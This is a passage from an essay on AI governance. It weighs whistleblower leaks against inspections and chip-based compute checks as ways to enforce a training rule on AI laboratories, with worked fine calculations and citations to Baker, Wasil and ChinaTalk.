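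Leaks would deter a large program more easily than a small one, because a smaller fine is enough when a leak is more likely. Suppose breaking the rule is worth $100 million to a laboratory, and every useful leak leads to a fine. If a single project has a 6% chance of a useful leak over two years, the fine would have to exceed about $1.7 billion to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the laboratory ran 20 such projects for the same total gain, the chance of at least one useful leak would be 70%, and a fine of about $143 million would be enough.

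Avoiding vendors also has a drawback. Baker and colleagues give the example of a country that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The country might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could report the project. Similarly, a laboratory that stopped using vendors would have to employ its own bankers and lawyers to write tasks. These employees would know which company they worked for, and they would have more legal protection than contractors if they reported it.

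Critics can reply that a rule enforced through leaks catches only careless developers. A laboratory that trained a dangerous agent with ten trusted engineers might never leak, while another might face inspectors over a borderline order because its vendor left a Google Doc open. Laboratories would also learn to hide their work better, so the public would learn less about conversational training too. Even two years without a leak would be weak evidence that a laboratory was obeying the rule.

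This objection is decisive against a rule enforced only through leaks, but weaker if leaks supplement inspections and checks on computing power. Wasil and colleagues compare such a combination to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because one method covers the holes in another.

Leaks may become less useful as evidence if laboratories stop needing outsiders to train agents. ChinaTalk suggests that once a product has been on the market too long, a developer might as well have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build a similar environment. If models could do most of this work, a laboratory would need fewer vendors and contractors, so fewer people would be in a position to leak and there would be fewer files to be leaked. Inspectors would then have to rely more on checks built into chips or attached to them. Baker and colleagues expect that violators will be able to circumvent these checks until research progresses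 substantially.
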